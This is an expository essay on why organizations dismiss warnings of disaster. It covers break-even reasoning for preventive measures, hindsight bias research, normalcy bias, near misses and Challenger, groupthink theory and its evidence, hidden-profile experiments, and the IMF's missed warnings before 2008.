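Officials can plan without certainty by asking how likely a disaster would have to be for a preventive measure to pay for itself. Suppose a measure costs £50 million a year and would avert 20 percent of a £100 billion loss. It breaks even if the disaster has a 1 in 400 chance of happening each year. Officials then only have to decide whether they have good grounds for putting the chance below 1 in 400, without estimating the chance itself. Never having seen the disaster happen is weak evidence that the chance is that low, since an event with a 1 in 400 chance each year would probably not occur in a given century.

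An organization can handle disagreement between experts in much the same way. If their estimates run from 0.1 percent to 2 percent a year, the original program is worth between £20 million and £400 million. Even the most skeptical expert should agree to spending the first £20 million, and part of it could go toward finding out who is right.

Nothing in this method stops people from inventing a catastrophe so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify enormous spending. Before spending much, officials can reasonably ask how the disaster would come about, which steps have already happened somewhere, and what they would expect to see beforehand. A suicide hijacking scenario would have passed this test in 1999, because terrorists had already carried out each part of it separately.

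### Two scenarios that did not come true

In February 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. It was a swine flu that seemed related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, for which Congress provided about $135 million. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. The government stopped the program in December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it.

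The decision to make a vaccine was sensible, although the case is a standard warning against acting on frightening scenarios. As a hypothetical example, if a severe pandemic would have cost the country $50 billion and the vaccine would have averted half of that, the program would have broken even at a pandemic probability of about 1 in 185. Given what scientists knew that spring, few could have been sure that the risk was lower.

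The decision to start the injections is harder to defend. By October nobody had found an outbreak anywhere else, so an epidemic had become less likely, and the injections carried risks that storing the vaccine did not. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, argued for stockpiling the vaccine until the virus reappeared. That would have preserved most of the protection with far fewer side effects, although a fast-moving epidemic might have spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people.

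The other case did far more harm. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded in a national estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. Nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the war and the violence that followed.

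The analysts had grounds for suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, and intelligence agencies had underestimated its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. An analyst who had learned from that failure would lean toward a higher estimate. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on the Iraq case to support the point that a mistaken judgment was not necessarily unreasonable.

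However, the agencies stated their main conclusions with far more confidence than the evidence supported, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program. Inspectors were also back in Iraq from November 2002, and a few more months of their work would have done very little harm compared with a war. How much the estimate influenced President Bush's decision is disputed, but nobody could justify an invasion by considering only the threat from Iraq. The more drastic a response is, the more probable the threat has to be to justify it, and the damage the response would do has to be estimated honestly.

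The 9/11 Commission Report shows how easily people overlook this. It recommends that a president who wants to rally the country against a growing danger start a public debate about it, and cites the "calls to arms" over Iraqi weapons as a recent example. Six months before the report was published, David Kay, who had led the search for those weapons, had told the Senate that "we were almost all wrong".

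### How hindsight distorts the judgment

Anyone judging these decisions today knows how they turned out. Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. In *Hindsight bias*, he recalls how she showed people unfairly blaming the naval commander at Pearl Harbor for missing signals buried in noise. Fischhoff designed experiments to measure the effect of knowing the outcome.

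In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), students in Israel read short descriptions of little-known events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Others first read a sentence that gave one of the four as the true result, which for most of them was false. On average, students who were not told a result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those told the British had won gave it 57 percent.

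In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, the reported outcome seemed more likely to people who thought it had happened, by an average of about 11 percentage points. Believing they knew the result also changed which facts seemed important to them. Students who believed the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some severe setbacks.

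In another experiment, he told a new group the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still overrated its likelihood by about 9 points. He asked another group, who also knew the outcome, to guess how students who didn't know it had answered, and their guesses were too high by almost as much. The 9/11 commissioners wrote that before judging others they had asked themselves what people could reasonably have known at the time, but these results suggest that asking oneself is not enough to correct for hindsight.

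Hindsight bias is real but fairly modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, about the same size on a different scale. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for trivia questions, and it was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it.

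FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's original work, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in the planned comparisons, though pooling the data showed a very small effect. Both failures also studied depressive symptoms and report their results in similar words, so they may not be independent. The larger body of research still supports Fischhoff, but his 11 points should not be treated as a constant.

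On average, telling the students that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. A bias of that size could make a scenario that deserved a 30 percent chance seem nearly even to an inquiry, but it could not make a 1 in 10,000 chance look like an obvious danger. Members of real inquiries may be more biased than the students were, because they have spent months on one story that ends in many deaths, but no experiment has measured that.

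*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. He thinks helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work. An inquiry could do this by copying his method. It would give outside experts the files as they stood before the event, mixed with files on threats that came to nothing, and ask which ones they would have acted on. The experts would have to be unable to recognize the case, so an inquiry could find plenty of them for a factory accident or a failed product, but none for an attack as famous as 9/11.

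### A test that leaves out the outcome

Giroux, Coburn and colleagues note in *Hindsight bias and law* that legal decision-makers should consider only what was known at the time, although they often know that the outcome was bad. An inquiry can apply the same principle to a dismissed scenario by asking four questions.

1. **What else was on the desk?** Investigators should collect the other warnings that officials received in the same period, including those that came to nothing, and compare how credible they looked.
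2. **Why did officials doubt it?** A reason has to concern the evidence, the enemy or the machinery. "It sounded far-fetched" is Schelling's circle.
3. **What would the cheapest useful response have cost?** The rule for preparing gives the answer, if investigators use the lowest probability that a well-informed person would have defended then.
4. **How would officials have found out that they were wrong?** They might have assigned someone to watch for certain signs, or set a date to look again.

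A dismissal was unreasonable if officials passed over a measure worth taking even if the scenario was unlikely, and either had no real reason for the dismissal or had one they could easily have checked but didn't. They were unlucky if they had a good reason, kept watching, and could have prevented the disaster only through measures nobody would have accepted. The judgment should not depend on whether the disaster happened, so officials can be at fault even if it never did.

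American analysts did fairly well by this standard in 1962, although they were wrong. That September they judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because that would be a far greater risk than any it had taken before. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, admits in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* that "we came down on the wrong side". But the analysts had based their judgment on Soviet behavior, and the government kept looking. Photographs taken on 14 October, less than a month after the estimate, showed the missiles. The main weakness in this defense is that the CIA's own director, John McCone, had suspected missiles since August.

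The FAA did worse in 1999. Its reason for doubting a suicide hijacking depended on a guess about what al Qaeda wanted. The 9/11 Commission thought intelligence analysts could have informed that guess, but the CIA wrote no assessment of possible hijacking scenarios. Given what the FAA knew then, it could defend leaving cockpit doors as they were, but it had much less excuse for not warning crews, which would have been cheaper.

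## Why does a quiet past make disaster seem impossible?

By 1999, thirteen years had passed since terrorists last hijacked an American airliner. People tend to treat a quiet spell like that as stronger evidence of safety than it is. Psychologists have studied how people judge a risk after a long run of uneventful days. That is closer to the position of an airline regulator or a ministry than the situation disaster researchers have studied, in which people respond to a danger that has already arrived.

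### Normalcy bias

The idea of normalcy bias comes from research on floods, storms and other disasters. The sociologist Thomas Drabek reviewed several decades of this research in *Human System Responses to Disaster* (1986) and concluded that people's first response to a warning is disbelief. In 1994 the psychologists Haim Omer and Nahman Alon described normalcy bias as underestimating the probability of a disaster or the disruption it would cause.

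Researchers mostly observed people checking what they had been told. In *How to Get Out Alive*, Ripley (2005) cites a later study by Drabek of people whom officials had told to leave before a hurricane or flood. Most consulted four or more sources, such as relatives, newscasters and officials, before deciding what to do. Disaster researchers call this checking "milling".

The observation is better supported than the explanation for it. Most alarms are false, so someone who asks around before abandoning a house may just be careful. Michael Lindell, a disaster researcher, told Ripley that disbelief is the most reasonable first reaction, since most people never experience a disaster. Checking becomes a bias only if people keep discounting what they learn, or if they use up time they need to get away.

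### The smoke-filled room

People also take cues from each other. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two confederates who had been told to ignore it.

Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants, and someone reported the smoke in three of the eight groups, or 38 percent. Students who were alone reported it 75 percent of the time. If each group member had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. The effect is therefore much larger than a drop from 75 to 38 percent.

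The students who stayed had noticed the smoke but decided it was something harmless, such as steam or vapor from the air conditioning. Each saw that the others were calm and seems to have taken that as a sign that nothing was wrong.

The samples were small, with ten students in the condition that used confederates. The result also depends on the danger being ambiguous. The podcast Skeptoid contrasts the experiment with a study of video recordings of street conflicts in three places, where at least one bystander stepped in about 90 percent of the time, and more often when more people were around. A fight is easier to recognize than the danger behind smoke from a vent, and early warnings are usually more like the smoke.

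### Leaving the World Trade Center

The danger on 11 September 2001 was far more obvious, yet many people in the towers still looked for confirmation. The federal study of the evacuation, *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005), included telephone interviews with 803 randomly selected survivors. In the north tower, the first one hit, the median survivor took 3 minutes to start leaving, and on the floors just below the impact the median was 5 minutes. Ripley gives an average of 6 minutes for the survivors, which is probably higher than the medians because a few people waited as long as half an hour.

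Ripley interviewed Elia Zedeño, who was on the 73rd floor of the north tower and felt the building lurch. Zedeño wanted somebody to tell her everything was all right. A colleague instead shouted at her to get out, but she still walked in circles looking for things to take.

Averill and colleagues built a statistical model of the delays. Smoke, damage and other signs of danger led people to seek information, which led them to prepare to leave, and preparing took time. So people who saw more signs of danger tended to start leaving later. How much danger people felt they were in had no direct effect on the delay. Disbelief can't account for all of the delay, because people near the impact were also more likely to be trapped by debris or helping injured colleagues.

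On September 11, 2001, most people in the World Trade Center's south tower evidently took the fire in the north tower seriously, which is evidence against a strong version of normalcy bias. Over 90 percent of the south tower's survivors had started to leave before the second plane hit it, 16 minutes after the first plane hit the north tower. That figure is biased because people who stayed on the upper floors were much less likely to survive to be interviewed. But Averill and colleagues also estimated that about 75 percent of everyone above the 78th floor, including those who later died, had got below the impact zone in time. Building staff had even announced at about 9:00, a few minutes before the second impact, that people should return to their offices.

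### How many people freeze?

Popular accounts often claim that most people freeze in an emergency. io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias* says that about 70 percent of people in a disaster show normalcy bias, but cites no study for the number. The Week's *The last word* credits the survival psychologist John Leach with a "10-80-10" theory, in which 10 percent of people stay calm, 80 percent are stunned and 10 percent lose control. Ripley gives a similar split and cites Leach for the phrase "stunned and bewildered".

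Leach (2004), in *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency*, analyzed witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official inquiries into shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies. Witnesses frequently mentioned freezing, but his abstract gives no percentage. Such reports could not provide a reliable one, because witnesses remember the passenger who sat motionless and nobody counts the passengers who didn't freeze.

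The percentages seem to go back to the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst, who described reactions during and after disasters in *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951). *The emergency reaction questionnaire* (Zsido, Csokasi and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 15 percent of the survivors he interviewed acted in an organized way, 15 percent froze completely, and the other 70 percent showed different levels of disorganized behavior. Other summaries of his work call the majority stunned and bewildered. Neither version supports the claim that most people freeze, because a bewildered person may still be walking toward an exit.

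Later evidence doesn't give a single figure for how many people freeze. In *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster*, about half of 125 survivors of various European disasters said they had reacted calmly and rationally, and only a minority said they had not reacted at all, though the interviews took place an average of four years after the events. In a laboratory experiment that Ripley describes, about 45 percent of people stopped moving or speaking for 30 seconds or more when they had to do unfamiliar tasks under pressure. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* accepts the figure of 15 percent for freezing, but distinguishes it from the stronger claim that survivors in general are helpless. The 15 percent figure is the most defensible, but it depends heavily on interviews from more than seventy years ago.

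### Risks people read about and risks they live with

Experiments on how people learn about rare events are relevant to an official who ignores a danger for years. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read a description of the possible results and their probabilities. The others had to learn by pressing two buttons, one for each gamble, to see sample results. They could do this as many times as they liked before making a choice that counted.

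In one choice, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned by sampling. People tend to give a rare event more weight than its probability warrants when they read about it, and less when they learn about it from experience.

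Much of the difference comes from small samples. The typical student drew about 15 times, seven or eight from each button. Someone who draws seven times from the risky button has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the large loss.

Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 participants. Small samples were the largest cause, because people stopped exploring before they had seen every possible outcome. A gap remained even when the researchers removed nearly all sampling error, so people also seem to weigh experienced probabilities differently. The gap varied by problem and was larger when one option was safe.

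Suppose a disaster has a 1-in-50 chance of striking each year. A public official who serves for five years has about a 90 percent chance (0.98⁵) of never seeing it, and one who serves for 30 years still has about a 55 percent chance. Most officials who don't prepare for it will leave office with records that look as good as if they had.

Five years without a disaster should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk, so someone who feels confident because of them has inferred far too much. Suppose an official initially thinks the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 50 or 1 in 500. Five quiet years are 90 percent likely under the higher estimate and 99 percent likely under the lower one. By Bayes' rule, the official's confidence in the higher estimate should fall from 50 percent to about 48 percent. After fifty quiet years, it should still be about 29 percent.

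Small disasters can mislead people too. The geographer Robert Kates interviewed people living on American flood plains and wrote in 1962 that they were "prisoners of their experience". They tended not to worry about floods worse than the worst one they remembered. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Normalcy bias* applies this idea to whole societies. Once a government has stopped the regular minor floods, people build on the flood plain, so a major flood can destroy much more.

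### Near misses

People often count a near miss as a success, though they should learn more from it than from a quiet year, because it shows how a disaster could happen. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a space mission with a design flaw. They rated the manager about as highly when luck alone had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and much lower when the same flaw had destroyed it.

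In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants operating a simulated Mars rover to decide whether to drive on. The forecast gave a 95 percent chance of a severe storm, which would have a 40 percent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. They told half of the participants that the rover had already driven through storms unharmed. About three quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

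Both groups said the risk of failure was 40 percent. The bolder group could reasonably have thought that a rover that survives several storms may be tougher than its designers expected, but then its estimate would have been lower. The near misses had made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it, so showing them the correct figure would not fix the problem.

In later work on hurricanes and other hazards, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that the effect depends on how people see the event. People became less cautious after an event they saw as a disaster avoided, and more cautious after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. An engineer's report could describe the same incident either way.

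Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found something similar in the safety records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of serious danger.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA had imagined this failure, and since 1982 had listed the joint among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

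The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years reconstructing NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and published her findings in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage that the design did not allow for, which she called the normalization of deviance. They had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that managers broke them to keep to a schedule.

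Engineers first found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Tests suggested that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and there was a second ring as a backup. The engineers concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the next flights seemed to confirm it. Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly acknowledged a sign of danger formally, reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew safely. Each acceptance became a precedent for the next, although the damage was getting worse. In April 1985 the main ring in one joint failed completely and gas began to erode the backup.

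On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. The booster joints were sealed with rubber rings, which harden and seal more slowly in the cold, and the forecast was well below the 53°F of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, partly because the evidence linking leaks to cold was incomplete. Gas had leaked past a ring on a 75°F flight as well as on the coldest one. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Other writers have blamed groupthink for the decision, but Vaughan's account puts more weight on the previous five years, in which the same people had repeatedly certified that damaged rings were safe.

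The engineers had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found the link by including the flights without damage. Only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings, but all 4 flights at 63°F or below did.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also objected to the claim that a ring eroded by a third of the critical amount had a "safety factor" of three. The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so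 erosion showed that something was wrong.

NASA's 24 successful shuttle flights before the Challenger accident could not have settled the disagreement about the risk. If the engineers' estimate of one loss in 100 flights was right, there was still a 79 percent chance of 24 flights without a loss. By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

### Do these findings apply to organizations?

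A ministry planning for floods has months or years to think, a trained staff, and records that go back further than anyone's career, so evidence about people in a burning building is of little use in predicting what the ministry will do. Freezing, in particular, is a reaction to sudden stress and has no real counterpart in a planning office. The term "normalcy bias" usually doesn't explain why a ministry failed to act.

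Agencies seek confirmation of warnings, as they did with the uncorroborated reports of aircraft plots in 1998, often because their rules require it or they have dealt with many false alarms. The delay matters only if the disaster might happen before the warning is confirmed. People in the World Trade Center had minutes, whereas a health ministry that waits two years for better evidence on a pandemic may lose nothing if none comes in that time, or a great deal if one does.

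The smoke-filled room experiment applies less directly to organizations than it seems to. Latané and Darley's students were strangers, and none of them had the job of watching for smoke, whereas an organization can give someone that job. Banks and regulators before 2008 might still have been reassured by seeing that the others were calm. But the division of labor between the CIA and the FBI is enough to explain why the CIA's director left the Moussaoui case to the FBI.

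The problem of small samples applies to any official who relies on personal experience, however calm or expert. Unlike the students, organizations can correct for this by consulting records from other countries and earlier decades, as insurers do, though it is less certain that they will. Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez (2011) found that when people had both an accurate description of a gamble and repeated feedback from playing it, they chose much like people who had only the feedback. Several quiet years may likewise outweigh a written risk assessment, although nobody seems to have tested this on senior officials.

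The research on near misses is the most likely to apply to organizations, because it includes NASA staff and airline records. Vaughan's case also applies directly, since it happened inside an organization, but she studied it because it ended in disaster. Engineers accept small anomalies all the time, and most of them never cause an accident. Challenger can therefore show how an organization gets used to a warning sign, but not how often that ends badly. NASA did repeat the pattern with foam, which had struck shuttles on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. The investigators of that accident, with Vaughan's help, compared the foam to the O-rings.

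## Does groupthink explain dismissed warnings?

Groupthink is probably the most popular explanation of why groups of capable people ignore warnings, and several researchers have applied it to the Challenger launch. The psychologist Irving Janis set out the theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised it in 1982. The theory is about small groups that meet to make a decision, such as a president and his advisers. Janis's claims were more specific than the everyday meaning of "groupthink", and researchers have tested some of them.

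### Janis's theory

Janis thought that certain conditions make the members of a group want to agree, and that this desire stops them from examining their plan properly.

1. **Conditions.** Janis considered cohesion the most important condition, meaning that members like each other or value belonging to the group. He also listed faults in how a group works: it is cut off from outsiders, its leader promotes a favorite option, or it has no methodical procedure. In 1982 he added members with similar views, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem.
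2. **Symptoms.** The wish to agree produces eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, assume they are morally right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, believe that everyone agrees, and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.
3. **Defects in the decision.** The group does not think through its goals, the alternatives or the risks of its preferred plan. It never returns to options it has rejected. It looks for too little information, favors whatever supports the plan, and prepares nothing in case the plan fails.
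4. **Outcome.** A decision with these defects is more likely to end badly.

### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. According to the Kennedy School of Government's *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, President Kennedy refused to rescue them with American forces because he feared that the Soviet Union would respond by moving on Berlin. He later asked, "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis writes in *Groupthink*, an early draft of his argument, that stupidity was not the explanation, because Kennedy's advisers were among the most talented in the history of American government.

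Janis thought the advisers had failed to question the CIA's assumptions. They believed, for example, that the exiles could join guerrillas in the Escambray Mountains if the landing failed, but the mountains were about 80 miles away across swamps. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, had objected to the invasion in memos to Kennedy but said little in the meetings. The president's brother Robert told him privately to stop pressing the point because the president had made up his mind. Janis saw Schlesinger as censoring himself and Robert Kennedy as a mindguard.

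But an aide who hears that the president has decided has good reason to stop arguing, however close the group is. Roderick Kramer, an organizational psychologist at Stanford, reexamined the case in 1998 using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis didn't have. He concluded that the advisers' efforts to stay on good terms mattered less than Janis thought, and that Kennedy had judged his options mainly by their political consequences. Kennedy had attacked the previous administration over Cuba during his campaign, so his opponents could have called him weak if he had cancelled the invasion plan he inherited from it. On Kramer's reading, the decision failed mostly because of how political risks were weighed against military ones, and a franker discussion of the military risks might not have changed it.

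*Ships in the Night* (Gleijeses, 2009) draws on documents and interviews with people from the CIA, the White House and the State Department. It concludes that the CIA and the White House had agreed to the Bay of Pigs plan but understood it differently. The CIA expected Kennedy to send in American forces rather than let the invasion fail, while the White House thought the exiles could escape to the mountains.

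A month after the invasion, Schlesinger advised Kennedy on controlling the CIA. In a memo posted by the National Security Archive (2026), he wrote that the interesting thing about British intelligence was how the government kept its clandestine service "under continuous policy control". Kennedy had asked him about reorganizing the CIA, so the memo is not a full diagnosis of the failure, but it fits Gleijeses's account better than Janis's.

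### Which links have support?

In 1979, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the theory by analyzing leaders' public statements in several of Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases talked about the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more than leaders in the cases Janis admired. They did not criticize their opponents more, although the theory predicts that they would. Public statements are weak evidence of what happened in private, however, because leaders make them to persuade. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews this study and most of the others from the theory's first quarter century.

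In 1992 Tetlock and four colleagues compared ten group decisions. They used historical accounts to describe each group's behavior on a standard set of items, then measured how closely each description matched an ideal case of groupthink. The results agreed with Janis's classification of his seven main cases. But the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 did not fit the pattern, so a group can apparently fail disastrously without groupthink.

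Tetlock's team also estimated the strength of the links in Janis's chain. They found strong links from faults in organization and procedure to the wish to agree, from that wish to the symptoms of groupthink, and from the symptoms to poor decision-making. Cohesion and outside stress had only weak links to the wish to agree. Ten cases are very few for a model of this kind. The historians also knew how each decision had turned out, so hindsight may have affected their accounts of the meetings.

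Clark McCauley had found a similar pattern in 1989. He reanalyzed Janis's cases as eight decisions, counting the Cuban missile crisis as two. All eight groups were cohesive, but he classified only six of the decisions as groupthink, so cohesion could not explain the difference. The best predictors were insulation, a leader who promoted an option, and members with similar views. Cohesion also doesn't explain why the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis were handled differently, since many of the same advisers took part in both. Kennedy had changed how they worked before the missile crisis, and he stayed away from some of the meetings so that people would speak freely.

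McCauley's count is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that groupthink explains dismissed warnings. Pearl Harbor is the clearest example of a dismissed warning among Janis's main cases, because Admiral Kimmel and his advisers concentrated on training despite warnings that Japan might attack. McCauley found only three of his eight conditions for groupthink there, the fewest of any case. He found four in the Marshall Plan, one of Janis's two models of good decision-making.

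Laboratory studies provide even less support for the claim that cohesion leads to groupthink. Experimenters created cohesion by, for example, using groups of friends or telling strangers that their personalities matched. In three of the eleven studies that Esser reviewed, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted. A plausible reason is that people feel safer disagreeing with friends. In 1994, Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine experiments and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though cohesion may do harm in large groups whose members are bound mainly by liking each other. Defenders of Janis can fairly object that students who have just met are very different from members of a cabinet.

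The evidence about leaders is more consistent. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups with directive leaders used less of the available information and proposed fewer solutions. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that groups tended to accept a solution that a directive leader stated early, though members privately agreed with it less. McCauley thought something like this had happened at the Bay of Pigs, where advisers publicly went along with a plan they had not privately accepted. That behavior is better described as compliance with a leader than as a close group's shared illusion.

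The last link, between a poor process and a poor outcome, also has some support. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth scored 19 international crises from 1947 to 1973 for defects in American decision-making. Crises with more of these defects had worse results for American interests and led to more international conflict. This finding applies to careless decisions in general, and a group can be careless for many reasons besides wanting to agree.

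### Why the theory is so popular

By the late 1990s, authors were citing Janis more than 100 times a year, but researchers had published only tens of empirical studies. *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter from Montgomery College, reports that fewer than two dozen studies addressed groupthink itself between 1972 and 1998. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that researchers had still adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables, with mixed results.

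In 1998 Sally Riggs Fuller and Ramon Aldag attacked groupthink's popularity, comparing the theory to "Tonypandy", a word from a Josephine Tey detective novel for a false story that people keep repeating even though the facts are available. They thought people had accepted the theory without enough evidence. Aldag later wrote in The Psychologist that Janis had relied on case studies and apparently considered experiments sterile and artificial. He and Fuller had also counted at least four meanings of "groupthink".

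Much of the dispute is about how many of the symptoms a case must show. Fuller and Aldag wanted all of them, a standard that few real cases could meet. Esser treats groupthink as a syndrome that a researcher can diagnose from the overall pattern. In 1989, he and Joanne Lindoerfer applied this approach to the official report on Challenger and found 88 statements relevant to the theory, about two thirds of which supported it. But the commission was investigating a disaster, so it had more reason to record pressure and silence than ordinary arguments. If a few symptoms are enough, most decisions that end badly will count as groupthink, and so will many that end well.

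In 1998, Esser thought it was too early to accept or reject groupthink theory, and valued it mostly for the research it had stimulated. That assessment is fair to the theory as a whole but too generous to its claim about cohesion, which is the part most people remember.

### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also miss a warning because its members spend their time discussing what they all know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose the best candidate. When Stasser and Titus divided the information so that each member knew only some of that candidate's strengths, only about 18 percent did.

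Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two candidates:

| | What each judge knows | What the three judges know together |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| Candidate B | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

All three judges know the same three weaknesses of candidate A and the same three strengths of candidate B. Each judge also knows two strengths of A and two weaknesses of B that the others don't. All three therefore start out preferring B, and they will choose A, the better candidate, only if they share what they know.

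Stasser and Titus explained part of the problem with simple probability. If each person has a chance *p* of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to *n* people will come up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In a group of six where *p* is 30 percent, a fact has an 88 percent chance of coming up if everyone knows it and a 30 percent chance if only one person does. This difference arises even if nobody is afraid, loyal or eager to agree.

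In 2012 Li Lu and two colleagues combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, tasks in which each group member starts with only part of the information. Groups given these tasks were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. This probably compares odds. If so, when 80 percent of fully informed groups solve a task, about 33 percent of the others would solve it. Larger groups spent a greater share of their discussion on facts that everyone knew.

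The result does not depend on members having different aims. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, members had the same goals and were paid for good choices, but most groups still chose the worse option. Sharing every fact is not enough to prevent this. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals misleading partial information and then a written discussion that contained all the facts. Most still chose wrongly, because they judged the new facts by whether they fitted the preference they had already formed. Groups do better when they think a problem has a provably correct answer, as Stasser and Dennis Stewart found in 1992 with a murder mystery, but few warnings about the future come with such an answer.

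These findings are much stronger than those on cohesion, but they do not show how often organizations make this mistake. The experimenters made the facts known to only one person decisive, whereas in a real meeting many such facts are irrelevant. The people who held the clues to the 9/11 plot mostly never met, though the experiments give a reason to doubt that a meeting would have been enough.

### The IMF before the financial crisis

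The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn its member countries about risks. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, concluded that the IMF had given few clear warnings between 2004 and 2007. The IMF's main message was still optimistic in April 2007. The evaluators blamed "a high degree of groupthink", among other causes.

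People inside the IMF had raised the alarm. In spring 2005 a member of the Executive Board, which represents the member countries, called the favorable outlook "the calm before the storm". That August the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned at a conference in Jackson Hole that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks and cause a full-blown liquidity crisis. The IMF put his speech on its website, but nobody changed its work program or its main publications in response. The evaluators heard that most staff considered financial markets stable and thought his scenario improbable, that some colleagues resented him for moving into their area of work, and that nobody was clearly responsible for following up.

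The evaluators cited Janis but defined groupthink as the tendency of homogeneous, cohesive groups to stay within one paradigm without challenging its premises. At the IMF, the paradigm was that markets would discipline themselves and that crises were unlikely in advanced economies, which many economists outside the IMF also believed. This differs from a small group of advisers suppressing their doubts to keep the peace, because an economist who sincerely believes that large banks are sound has no doubts to suppress.

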